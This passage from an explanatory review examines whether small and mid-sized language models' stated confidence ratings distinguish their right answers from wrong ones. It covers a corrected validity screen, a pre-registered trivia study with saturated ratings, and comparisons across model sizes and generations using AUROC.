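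This was supposed to show that the screen predicts how well a model does at selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Cacioli withdrew the claim in November because the comparison was nearly circular and some of the data were wrong.

The test was circular because the screen's verdicts and the AUROC both came from the same keep-or-withdraw decisions on the same questions, although the AUROC also used the bets. For a signal with only two levels, RBS determines the AUROC exactly, so finding different AUROCs among models sorted by RBS is not new evidence. An independent test would have needed a separate set of questions or an outcome that didn't depend on those decisions.

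The wrong data mostly concerned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose confidence had seemed strongly inverted. In one part of the battery, which used free-text answers, R1 declined to answer 71 questions. The software recorded a default of "keep" and "bet" for nearly all such non-answers, and the scoring counted them as errors. R1 therefore appeared to have made 77 errors and to have stood by most of them. Its April value of L was 0.922, which is 71/77, and every one of the confident errors came from the software's defaults.

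Without the non-answers, R1 made 6 errors on 452 questions, and the correlation between its decisions and its correctness went from −0.798 to +0.027. Before the correction, its accuracy had appeared to fall from 85% to 11% when a user kept only its most confident tenth of answers. The corrected accuracy stays near 98% however many answers the user keeps. R1 is still Invalid, but now because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Six errors are too few to show whether it withdraws wrong answers even more readily.

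In the corrected battery, one model is Invalid, four are Indeterminate and fifteen are Valid. Valid models still have a higher average AUROC than Indeterminate ones (0.644 against 0.532), but the circularity remains, and Cacioli now presents these numbers only as descriptive.

Several other claims also proved wrong or unsupported. When Cacioli drew random halves of the battery, with 226 questions each, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time, though he had said that verdicts were stable with 100 to 150 questions. He had also reported that the screen carried over to ratings that Daniel Yang and colleagues collected from 11 models in 2024, with a correlation of 0.894 between L and AUROC, but nobody had calculated those results from the released data.

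Cacioli says he found the errors in two reviews that he carried out with Anthropic's Claude, and he lists each claim that failed. This leaves no independent evidence that a Valid verdict predicts anything a user would care about. He chose the new rules using the same data he then applied them to, and says the verdicts are only descriptive until someone tests the screen on new data.

### The verdict depends on the cut point

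Applying the screen to 0–100 ratings requires choosing where high confidence starts, whereas keep-or-withdraw decisions already have two categories. When the ratings are saturated, this choice can determine the screen's verdict.

In the 500-answer example, the only ratings are 100 and 80. With a cut point of 50, all 500 answers count as highly confident. L is 1, and the lower end of its interval is 0.96, well above the required 0.90. The verdict is Invalid. With a cut point of 90, L is 0.85, Fp is 0.02, and RBS is −0.13 with an interval from about −0.21 to −0.07. The verdict is Valid. (The April version would have rejected these ratings at either cut point, since 95.4% of them are 100.)

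Both verdicts accurately describe the same ratings. A system that sends an answer to a human whenever the rating is below 50 would never send one and would catch no errors. If the threshold were 90, it would catch the 15 errors rated 80.

Real models behave much the same way. In Cacioli's atlas, which uses exam questions from a collection called MMLU, the median model rated its confidence at 90 or more on 91% of the questions. With a cut point of 50, Cacioli found that 24 of the 33 models were Invalid. With cut points between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. At 100, most verdicts reversed again, because most right answers had ratings a little below 100 and so counted as low-confidence.

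| Data | Cut point of 50 | Cut point of 90 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 models, 1,500 MMLU questions | 24 Invalid | 28 to 29 Valid |
| 20 of these models, a second set of 500 MMLU questions | 9 Invalid, 7 Indeterminate | 14 to 15 Valid |
| Yang and colleagues' data, 110 pairs of a model and a question set | 94 Invalid | about half Valid |

The April screen split ratings into low and high confidence, either at 50 or at each model's median. The median adapts to models that never go below 80, but it counts half of a model's answers as low-confidence. If most of the answers are right, about half of the right answers must be low-confidence too. That puts Fp near 0.50, the threshold for Invalid, however good the ratings are. When many ratings are tied, an exact split is impossible, and the verdict depends on which side the tied answers are placed. Version 0.3 uses only fixed cut points.

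Verdicts at a cut point of 50 are also less repeatable than at higher ones. When twenty models rated two different samples of MMLU questions, their verdicts agreed 65% of the time at 50, 80% at 90 and 90% at 95. This makes sense because a typical model gives very few ratings below 50, so its verdict at that cut point depends on whether those few fall on wrong answers.

Someone could easily abuse this by trying several cut points and reporting the one that gives a Valid verdict, since each extra try gives useless ratings another chance to pass by luck. Cacioli recommends choosing a single cut point in advance, preferably the threshold the finished system will use, and reporting AUROC on the original ratings separately.

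A Valid verdict at a high cut point can also mean very little. It shows that low ratings are more common on wrong answers than on right ones and that chance doesn't easily explain the difference, but the difference may be tiny. Google's Gemma 3 12B was Valid at 95 on both sets of MMLU questions, although its AUROC in the atlas was 0.505.

### Keeping an answer and rating it are different tests

In April, Cacioli called the keep-or-withdraw question the harder test and said that a model that passed it would also pass with ratings from 0 to 100. If that had been true, a researcher could have screened a model once and relied on the result for both tests.

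The corrected data contradict this. Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B are all Valid on keep-or-withdraw questions, but all three are Invalid on MMLU ratings at cut points of 50 and 90. Conversely, R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen3 reasoning model failed the keep-or-withdraw test or made too few errors for a clear verdict, yet their 0–100 ratings separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as those of most large models. Across the 20 models that took both tests, there was almost no correlation between the two results (rank correlation of −0.07 with one set of MMLU questions and +0.07 with the other).

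It isn't clear how much of this comes from the form of the confidence question, because the test questions changed too. The battery's questions had two options and covered topics such as attention and social reasoning, while MMLU's have four and cover school and university subjects. Only a test that asks for both a rating and a keep-or-withdraw decision on the same questions could separate the two effects. Either way, a verdict holds for one model, one kind of question and one way of asking, and a small model that sensibly withdraws its bad answers may still give every answer a confidence of 100.

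### Is the screen better than a significance test?

The obvious alternative to the screen is to test whether the correlation between confidence and correctness is above zero. On the battery, the five models without a Valid verdict are exactly the five whose correlation is not significantly positive. The new rule makes this agreement almost inevitable, because in a two-by-two table RBS is negative exactly when the correlation is positive.

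The screen gives the reason for a failure, which affects what to do next, whereas a significance test alone would have labeled all five of these models "not significant". R1 withdrew nearly every answer, so its confidence should be asked for in a different way. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen3 reasoning model kept nearly every answer and made few errors, so they should be given harder questions or more of them. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano kept some answers and withdrew others with no detectable link to correctness, so their signal is best ignored.

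The first step, removing values that the software supplied, may be more useful than all the other steps combined. Such default values produced R1's inverted confidence, and filler ratings of 50 made GPT-oss-120B's confidence look useless in the atlas. A significance test would not have caught either problem, and for R1 it would have given a wrong result that was highly significant.

For 0–100 ratings, however, a researcher can get most of the screen's benefit without its one-word labels, which can mislead. The share of answers at each rating shows whether the model uses the whole scale. L and Fp at the planned threshold show what a user would miss and what they would check needlessly, and AUROC with its interval shows how well the ratings rank the answers.

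A model's stated confidence can carry some information about whether its answers are right even when the screen labels the model Invalid. Gemma 3 4B is Invalid at a cut point of 90, yet the interval for its AUROC, 0.502 to 0.553, lies just above chance. For a clearer example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 200 wrong, and gives low confidence to only eight answers, all of them wrong. Its L is 0.96, with an interval that starts at 0.92, so the screen labels it Invalid, but a significance test would find a clear relationship between its confidence and its correctness. Anyone using the model should take low confidence seriously, and should also know that the model gave high confidence to the other 192 wrong answers.

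## What did the pre-registered test of seven 3–9B models find?

Cacioli pre-registered the trivia test in which he labelled seven small models Invalid. He filed his hypotheses, their thresholds and his analysis plan in a public registry on 15 April 2026, before the main run, so he could not adjust them to fit the results.

The April text appears to be the only version of the trivia study. When Cacioli corrected the screen in November, he replaced three papers and announced revisions of two more, but the trivia study was not among them, so its verdicts are still based on the old rules.

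### Models, questions and prompts

The seven models are Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The last is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model, R1, so it writes out its reasoning before answering.

Each model answered the same 524 questions, drawn at random from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. The models answered from memory, without reference text. They all used greedy decoding and were stored in a compressed format called Q5_K_M, which uses fewer than six bits per parameter on average instead of the usual 16.

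The instructions for the 0–100 ratings consisted only of "You are answering trivia questions" and the one-sentence request for a percentage from 0 to 100. They did not define 0 or 100, or encourage the models to use the middle of the scale.

In a second run, the models stated their confidence using ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", instead of the 0–100 scale. The two runs produced 8,384 outputs, including those from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which Cacioli kept for a side comparison of token probabilities.

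| Hypothesis | Registered threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings pile up at the top | Mean share of ratings at 95 or above exceeds 60% | 91.7% |
| Ratings fail the screen | At least four of seven models Invalid | Seven of seven |
| Categories rescue the ratings | At least two Invalid models no longer Invalid | None |
| Token probabilities don't predict ratings | Mean cross-validated R² below 0.20 in both formats | −0.60 for numbers, 0.03 for categories |

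Cacioli counts the first, second and fourth hypotheses as confirmed and the third as not confirmed. But a rule for confirming a hypothesis can be poor even if it was registered in advance, and only the first result needs no further argument.

### How full was the ceiling?

The share of confidence ratings at 95 or above ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the seven models. The model at 72.4% is an outlier, and the share averaged about 95% for the other six. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave more than 500 answers and rated none of them below 50.

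Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same kind of pile-up in six other language models. On three data sets, the three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all ratings on the usual 0–100 scale.

Cacioli's own figures show that the confidence of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B varied, although he describes it as a constant. A constant rating gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the lowest AUROC among the seven models was 0.527, for Qwen2.5 3B. Even the most saturated model rated about 3% of its answers below 95. The two models gave no ratings below 50, the cut point he had chosen for the screen.

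The highest AUROC was 0.683, for Llama 3.1 8B. Cacioli describes all seven values as modestly above chance.

### Does saturation destroy the order?

Cacioli's central argument is that saturation makes the ratings invalid, which is worse than making them poorly calibrated. Once ratings bunch at the top of the scale, Cacioli writes, "the ordinal relationships between trials have been lost at elicitation", and no later rescaling can recover them.

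Cacioli is right about rescaling, because it can't separate answers with the same rating. But seven AUROCs above 0.5 are hard to reconcile with a complete loss of order. Cacioli replies that the AUROCs depend on the 3–13% of ratings below the ceiling, and that a deployed system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of its inputs.

It helps to work out how much separation a saturated scale allows. Suppose every rating at the ceiling is the same number. Let *r* be the share of ratings below the ceiling and *e* the share of answers that are wrong, with *r* no larger than *e*. The best possible case is that every lower rating falls on a wrong answer, which gives:

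maximum AUROC = 0.5 + *r*/(2*e*)

Suppose a model gets 35% of its answers wrong, and it gives 95% of all its answers the same confidence and the other 5% a lower one. Its AUROC can't exceed 0.57. Saturation therefore severely limits AUROC, but the limit is above chance (0.5).

This formula gives an implausible result for Llama 3.1 8B. If the model got about 65% of the questions right, as it did on the categorical outputs that the parser could read, then with 13% of its ratings below the ceiling its AUROC could be at most 0.686. Its actual AUROC was 0.683, so nearly every rating below 95 would have to fall on a wrong answer. More likely, either Llama 3.1 8B is the outlier with 27.6% of its ratings below 95, or differences among its ratings within the ceiling, which covers 95 to 100, also help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that says 100 when it is right and 95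 when it is wrong has a ceiling rate of 100% and an AUROC of 1.

An AUROC of 0.683 also means that at some cut point the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 0.20, because a curve that stayed closer to the diagonal couldn't enclose that much area. The stated confidence therefore does rank right answers above wrong ones to some degree.

Qwen2.5 3B is much closer to Cacioli's description. If 175 of 500 answers were wrong, and all but 20 ratings were tied at the ceiling, an AUROC of 0.527 would mean that about 13 of the 20 lower ratings were on wrong answers, compared with 7 by chance. Contrary to Cacioli's reply, a system could act on those 20 ratings, but it would let about 162 wrong answers through.

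So the argument is a valid warning that a saturated rating can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it is wrong to conclude that the rating can do nothing. Cacioli has since moved to roughly this position, writing in November that stated confidence is "often an informative ranking".

### Two signs of order in the exploratory results

Two analyses outside the registered hypotheses point the same way. In one, Cacioli averaged the seven models' ratings for each question and compared the average with the question's difficulty. The rank correlation was 0.50. (Psychometricians usually express an item's difficulty as the share of people who get it right, so the positive sign presumably means that easier questions got higher ratings.)

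The correlation of 0.50 suggests that each model's stated confidence contains a little information about individual questions, and that averaging the seven models' ratings makes it detectable. A single model drops below 95 on only a few questions, but if the seven models' lower ratings fell independently, nearly half of the questions would get at least one. Cacioli concludes instead that the models have information about individual questions which "does not survive the verbalised readout", but averaging the verbalised ratings could not have produced this correlation if none of that information had survived in them.

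All seven models could be stating lower confidence on questions that look obscure, whether or not their answers are right, so this correlation doesn't show that any of them can pick out its own mistakes.

In the other analysis, the distilled DeepSeek model gave lower ratings when its written reasoning was longer, with a rank correlation of −0.41 over the 409 parseable outputs. The correlation was still −0.36 after Cacioli allowed for question difficulty. The ratings must vary a fair amount to produce a correlation of that size, which again doesn't fit a collapsed signal.

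Cacioli offers two explanations. One is what Miao and Ungar call the Reasoning Contamination Effect, in which working through a problem disturbs the confidence the model then states. The other is that harder questions take more words and get lower ratings. The adjustment for difficulty is some evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a question that is easy for most models may still be hard for this one. The analysis doesn't show whether the longer reasoning made the ratings better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

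### What survives the corrected screen?

All seven Invalid verdicts came from the April shortcut, which applied to models with more than 95% of their ratings on one side of the cut point. Cacioli dropped that shortcut in November, so the verdicts now depend on L, Fp and RBS. The published figures are enough to calculate some of them for the original cut point of 50.

Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B remain classified as Invalid under the corrected screen. Both had an L of 1, meaning they stated high confidence on every error, and both made well over the 35 errors the screen requires to confirm this classification.

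The other five models had L values from 0.949 to 0.986. The model at 0.949, which Cacioli doesn't name, is just below the 0.95 threshold, so it no longer fails on L. It doesn't fail on the other two indices either. It gave low ratings to 5.1% of its wrong answers but to fewer than 5% of its answers overall, which is how it triggered the shortcut, so it must have given low ratings to fewer than 5% of its right answers. Its Fp is therefore far below 0.50 and its RBS is below zero. If the published figures are correct, this model's verdict has to change.

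Whether the model becomes Valid or Indeterminate depends on a few answers. Suppose it got 350 answers right and 158 wrong, and gave low ratings to 8 of the wrong ones. It would be Valid if it gave low ratings to 6 or fewer of the right answers, and Indeterminate if it gave low ratings to 7.

The remaining four models probably stay Invalid at 50. The corrected screen requires 139 errors to confirm an L of exactly 0.95 and 97 to confirm 0.96. A model with 59% to 76% accuracy makes roughly 120 to 205 errors in 500 answers. A model that is very close to the threshold and unusually accurate could become Indeterminate.

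After the correction, at most six of the seven models are Invalid at a threshold of 50, which is still little support for the ratings. A threshold of 50 is useless for these models. Thresholds of 90 and 95 are more interesting because they divide the models' answers, but Cacioli reported no verdicts there. Given their AUROCs, several models might pass, although passing at a high threshold requires very little separation between right and wrong answers.

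He checked whether the April verdicts were repeatable by splitting the questions at random into halves of 262, and the verdicts agreed in all 14 combinations of model and format. But a model that puts nearly all its ratings above 50 will do so on any 262 questions, so the shortcut was bound to give stable verdicts whether or not they were correct. Under the new rules, a single rating could change the verdict for a model with an L of 0.949.

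### Do token probabilities predict the stated rating?

Cacioli's remaining hypothesis was that stated confidence would be only weakly related to the probabilities of the answer's tokens. He fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each rating from the average log-probability per token. He measured R², the share of variation in the ratings that the regression predicted, on answers left out of the fitting. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average rating.

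The 0–100 ratings had a mean R² of −0.60. This was almost entirely due to Qwen2.5 3B, whose R² was −4.61 because its ratings hardly varied. The other six models averaged about 0.07, and the median of all seven was 0.06.

The study's abstract and results section describe this result differently. The abstract gives a mean R² below 0.01 and concludes that token probabilities "did not usefully predict" the ratings. The results section gives −0.60 for numerical ratings and 0.03 for categorical ones, so the abstract's figure is true only of the numerical ratings. The results section also describes token probabilities and ratings as independent.

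The abstract's wording is safer. When nearly every rating is 95 or 100, a regression has little variation to analyze, so this saturation alone could have produced a result that met the registered threshold of 0.20. Token probabilities and ratings might still rank the answers in partly the same order.

A low R² doesn't mean the ratings are bad either. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), token probabilities explained only 5% to 8% of the variation in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence, but that confidence still reached an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA. Gemma also used much more of its confidence scale than the small models did. The weak link between token probabilities and ratings matters for small models mainly because their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than their ratings do. In Cacioli's other trivia study, token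 probabilities reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for three of the same seven models.

### Why did the ten categories fail?

Cacioli hoped that words might draw out variation that numbers didn't. Instead, most of the models stopped giving right answers.

| Model | Outputs parsed, of 524 | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 504 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161 | 105 |
| Mistral 7B | 523 | 13 |
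| Qwen2.5 3B | 503 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 521 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 523 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 71 | 18 |

Five models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly with the numeric prompt now got between 0.2% and 4.2%. (The abstract puts six models below 5%, but the distilled model got 25.4% of its few readable outputs right.)

Changing the confidence scale doesn't make a model forget trivia. Cacioli suspects that the prompt's wording interfered with answering, which he calls an interaction failure. He suggests that the ten classes, their labels or the instruction "NO REASONING OR EXPLANATION" may have caused it.

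The printed prompt suggests a simpler explanation, though this is an inference. It instructs the model to classify its confidence by how likely "the answer above" is to be correct, but does not include an instruction to answer the question. It is also a system prompt, which a model receives before the question, so there is no answer above it. A model that followed the prompt literally would return only a confidence category, such as "Almost certain", which the scorer would mark as a wrong answer. That would explain why the parser could read 96% or more of the outputs from the five models even though almost none of them were right.

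Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt with the same ten categories and nearly the same wording. The request makes sense there because the prompt shows the model the question and its earlier answer before asking for a category. With this prompt, Qwen2.5 7B, which got 4 of 521 answers right in Cacioli's version, reached an AUROC of 0.65.

Kumaran and colleagues also put the confidence instructions first when they collected the original answers from Gemma 3 27B, and the model still got 77% of the questions right, which is evidence against blaming the order of the instructions alone. But their prompt presumably kept its labelled space for an answer, and Gemma 3 27B is three times the size of the largest model in Cacioli's test. Cacioli has released the raw outputs, and reading a few dozen of them would settle the question.

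Small models can give an answer and a rating together when asked explicitly. Shen asked eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a whole-number rating in a fixed pattern, and ten of them gave a usable rating on more than 99% of questions.

The study therefore did not properly test the hypothesis about categories. The registered plan excluded any run with more than 30% parse failures, which removes Llama 3.1 8B and the distilled model. The other five models gave 49 right answers in 2,574 parsed outputs. Most models' ceiling rates fell to almost zero with the categories. This does not show that categories fix saturation, because hardly any answers were right and high confidence was rarely warranted.

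### How far the result reaches

Cacioli attributes the saturation to the combination of model, prompt and task, and says that a richer prompt might produce a usable signal. The study used one numeric prompt, one set of trivia questions and no sampling, so it can't show whether small models are unable to give a usable signal or the two-sentence instruction failed to elicit one.

He also says that AUROC is robust to model compression, citing his earlier work on token confidence in two formats of a single model, Llama 3 8B. In the less compressed format, AUROC rose from 0.629 to 0.668 on geography questions and fell from 0.710 to 0.680 on arts questions. Shifts of that size would matter for stated ratings with AUROCs as low as 0.527, and compression may affect stated ratings differently from token confidence.

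The parser also failed to find a rating for 18.8% of right answers but only 10.1% of wrong ones, contrary to the assumption in the analysis plan that failures would be unrelated to everything else. Counting the failures as unvarying ratings raised the mean ceiling rate only from 91.7% to 92.7%, so saturation isn't in doubt. The AUROCs are less certain, since they are probably too low if models tended to leave out the number on answers they would have rated 100, but too high if models left it out on right answers they would have rated 60.

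### Who marked the answers?

Cacioli doesn't describe how he decided which answers were right. This omission matters because his related work had serious problems with grading answers.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used a program that accepted an answer if it matched a listed alias exactly or was at least 85% similar to one as a string of characters. A human check of 1,200 judgements found that the program had missed 30.1% of the matches. Cacioli argued at the time that this affected all conditions alike, but by July he had found that it affected wordier models more, and he corrected the follow-up study that used the same program.

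It is unclear which scorer the April test used. The test came between that first study and the July correction, and it shared the first study's software version, graphics card, compression and three of its models, which suggests it also used the old scorer. But Mistral 7B got at least 59% of the April questions right, whereas the old scorer had given it 42.7% and the corrected one 56.0% in the follow-up study. That higher accuracy suggests a different scorer but doesn't rule out the old one, because the questions and decoding settings differed and the April prompt may have drawn shorter answers.

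The corrected scorer still makes mistakes. Human judges checked 630 more answers from seven models that Cacioli doesn't name, and found that 18.4% of the answers the scorer had rejected were right.

If marking errors like these are unrelated to the ratings, they make the separation look smaller than it is. Some right answers are counted as wrong but still have the ratings of right answers, which lowers an AUROC of 0.62 to about 0.60. The errors also raise L slightly, so a model whose true L is 0.945 could cross the 0.95 threshold because of them alone.

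But scoring errors may be related to confidence. In the follow-up study, the old scorer made Mistral's token confidence look better than it was, because the answers it wrongly rejected tended to have low token probabilities. It is unknown whether long answers also get lower stated ratings. The ceiling rates and the seven Invalid verdicts don't depend on the scoring, because the April shortcut used only the ratings. Every AUROC does, as do the values of L, Fp and RBS that decide a verdict under the corrected screen.

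## How do results vary across model families and sizes?

The trivia test couldn't show whether larger models rate their answers better, because it included only one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at two sizes. Shen's study of August 2026 compares eleven models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same questions with the same prompt. Accuracy rose with size in every family, but the AUROC of the stated confidence rose steadily on both question sets only in Qwen2.5, and only above 1.5 billion parameters.

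### Eleven models on one laptop

The models are Qwen2.5 at five sizes, Google's Gemma 3 at three, Meta's Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B, and its Llama 3.1 at 8B. All date from 2024 or early 2025. Shen ran compressed versions on a MacBook Air with 32 gigabytes of memory, using greedy decoding.

Shen used two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions on which many people hold a false belief. That false belief is usually one of the options. Shen set aside 200 questions from each set for other purposes and calculated the AUROCs on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions.

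In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right answer was the first option on all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Some small models favour one letter, and a preference for A would have looked like knowledge. Shen shuffled the options of every question before running any model, which reduced the score for always choosing A to 24.8%. Checking the option order first would prevent the same error in other evaluations that score answer letters on this version.

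| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.468 |
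| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.640 |

Shen gives no confidence intervals for these AUROCs. A rough calculation from the numbers of right and wrong answers gives margins of ±0.03 to ±0.06, though the many tied ratings probably make the true margins a little smaller. None of the four models below 2 billion parameters has an AUROC that clearly differs from chance (0.5) on either question set. Llama 3.2 3B's 0.468 on TruthfulQA is also within the margin of chance, so it isn't good evidence that the model tends to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

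The AUROCs for Llama 3.2 1B warrant extra caution because they leave out more than a quarter of its answers. The model followed the requested format on only 27.7% of questions, and a more forgiving parser raised the share with a usable rating to 71.6%.

### Accuracy grows faster than separation

Larger models can be more accurate without their stated confidence separating right answers from wrong ones much better. This is clearest in the Llama models. From 1B to 8B, accuracy on the science questions rose from 26.4% to 75.8%, while AUROC rose only from 0.531 to 0.538. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered twice as many science questions correctly as the 0.5B version, but its confidence ratings were no better at distinguishing errors from correct answers.

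Qwen2.5's AUROC rises at each step from 1.5B to 14B on both question sets. Most of these steps are small enough to be noise, but the 0.10 rise from 3B to 14B on the science questions is hard to attribute to chance.

Low accuracy does account for some of the AUROCs near 0.5. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among four options. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The best it could do is give a high rating to every answer it knows and a low one to every guess. A known answer then beats every wrong answer, and a lucky guess ties with it, which gives:

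maximum AUROC = 0.5 + *k*/(2*a*)

Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, which is about what guessing would give, so its maximum is 0.51. Llama 3.2 1B's is 0.54. These two models had almost nothing to be confident about, and their ratings on ARC tell us little about whether they could recognise an error. Qwen2.5 1.5B is a different case. With 66.5% accuracy its maximum is 0.92, and its AUROC was 0.492. (Real models have partial knowledge and firm misconceptions as well as blind guesses, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

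Larger models are also better calibrated, because their accuracy is closer to the high confidence that models of every size state. Qwen2.5's ECE on the science questions fell from 0.497 at 0.5B to 0.023 at 14B, but the median rating was between 80 and 100 for every model on both question sets and changed little with size. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that larger models judge their answers better. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) reported much the same for an older set of models, where most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy and little from lower confidence.

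One result in Shen's study should make us cautious even about Qwen2.5. Shen reran three models on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt, and all three had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. Qwen2.5 14B had led Gemma 3 1B by 0.14 with the original prompt, but its lead with the new one was at most about 0.04. Shen considers this a sign that the findings are robust, since the AUROCs are still weak, but it gives little support to the size effect.

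### Gemma 3 on exam questions

Gemma 3 improved with size on TruthfulQA but not on the science questions, where the 12B model had the lowest AUROC of the three. Cacioli's atlas also covers these three models, along with a larger Gemma 3 and two models outside the small range that are useful for comparison. Each model answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions. The accuracies below come from the published error counts, and the last column averages the AUROCs Cacioli calculated for six groups of subjects.

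| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, average of six subject groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9% | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 0.505 | 0.531 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.6% | 0.565 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.9% | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 88.1% | 0.793 | 0.772 |

Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of questions, so its ratings can do almost nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. The formula above gives it a maximum of about 0.74 on these questions, so low accuracy does not fully explain the poor separation in this case.

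The drop from 4B to 12B is probably not real. The 12B model's interval (0.473 to 0.534) overlaps the 4B model's, and the drop nearly disappears in the last column, which compares answers only within the same group of subjects. That suggests the 12B model gave slightly higher ratings in subjects where it made more errors, which would lower its overall AUROC. On MMLU, Gemma 3's stated confidence seems to give no separation at 1B, very little at 4B and 12B, and slightly more at 27B.

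On factual recall subjects, AUROC does rise with each increase in model size, from 0.501 to 0.564, 0.613 and then 0.674. This would fit the idea that larger models are better at distinguishing facts they have learned from facts they haven't. But factual recall is one of six subject groups and was singled out after the results were known, and the 12B figure is based on only 47 errors. Confirming the trend would require a test on new questions.

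GPT-oss-20B has an AUROC 0.23 higher than Gemma 3 27B despite being smaller, so size alone doesn't explain the gap between the top and bottom of this table.

### What changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

The jump in AUROC from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B is the largest between generations in the atlas. This could be because the newer model gives lower confidence ratings to the errors it still makes, which Cacioli calls a monitoring gain, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered Gemma 3's AUROC.

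An invented example shows how the second can happen. A model rates all its right answers 100. It also makes 100 errors, rating 90 of them 100 and ten of them 80, so its AUROC is 0.55. Its successor corrects 80 of the errors rated 100 and changes nothing else. Half of the 20 remaining errors are rated 80, so the AUROC rises to 0.75, even though the confidence rating on every question is the same as before.

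To tell the two apart, Cacioli took the 321 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly with a rating of at least 70, which were all or very nearly all of its errors. Gemma 4 31B answered 82.6% of these correctly. On the ones it still got wrong, its average rating was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3 27B's, which could be chance (p = 0.052). It also missed 32 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, and its average rating on those was 90.8. Cacioli concludes that the gain came mainly from removing errors.

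Anthropic's Claude Opus models show the other pattern. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but the average confidence rating on the remaining errors fell from 89.1 to 81.2.

Cacioli's conclusion about Gemma is plausible but not fully established. His test measures how far the ratings on persistent errors fell, whereas AUROC depends on how those ratings compare with the ratings on right answers. On the questions that Gemma 4 corrected, the average rating rose from 94.8 to 97.2, so the gap between right and wrong answers may have widened by about five points. That can reorder many answers when nearly all the ratings are close to the top of the scale. The two models' ratings of the same questions also had a rank correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.75 or more between Opus generations, so Gemma 4 evidently rates the questions differently as well as correcting errors.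 A more direct test would be to drop the corrected questions and recalculate Gemma 3 27B's AUROC on the rest. A result near 0.77 would mean that removing those errors is enough to explain the gain.

The same uncertainty applies to Qwen2.5. On the science questions, the 3B model made about 318 errors and the 14B model about 104, and Shen didn't compare the models question by question. The 14B model may be better at detecting its errors, or the errors it avoids may mostly be ones the 3B model made with high confidence. Users benefit either way, but only better error detection is likely to lower the model's ratings for wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

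### Older 7B models

Yang and colleagues' data give an idea of how early small models performed. All eleven models date from January to July 2024, so their results shouldn't be used to judge current models. Cacioli recalculated their AUROCs on ten question sets from the raw answers in November 2026.

Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B averaged 0.501 and did not exceed 0.508 on any question set. Within each question set, its ratings had a standard deviation of about one point on the 0–100 scale and took at most six distinct values. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 0.520 and, on every question set, gave at least 97% of its wrong answers a rating of 90 or more.

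All eleven models averaged 0.607, so the other nine averaged about 0.63. Most of those nine are much larger, which is some evidence that size has an effect, but the group also includes closed OpenAI models of unknown size.

The confidence ratings of the smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, were almost unrelated to its accuracy, and when the prompt contained example ratings, the model often copied one of them. Yang and colleagues therefore left it out of their comparison of prompts.

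Models of the same size have improved since then. Qwen1.5 7B's AUROC on ARC-Challenge was at most 0.508, while Qwen2.5 7B's was 0.579 in Shen's study. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the prompts and the selection of questions differed.

### Newer models, and models that reason first

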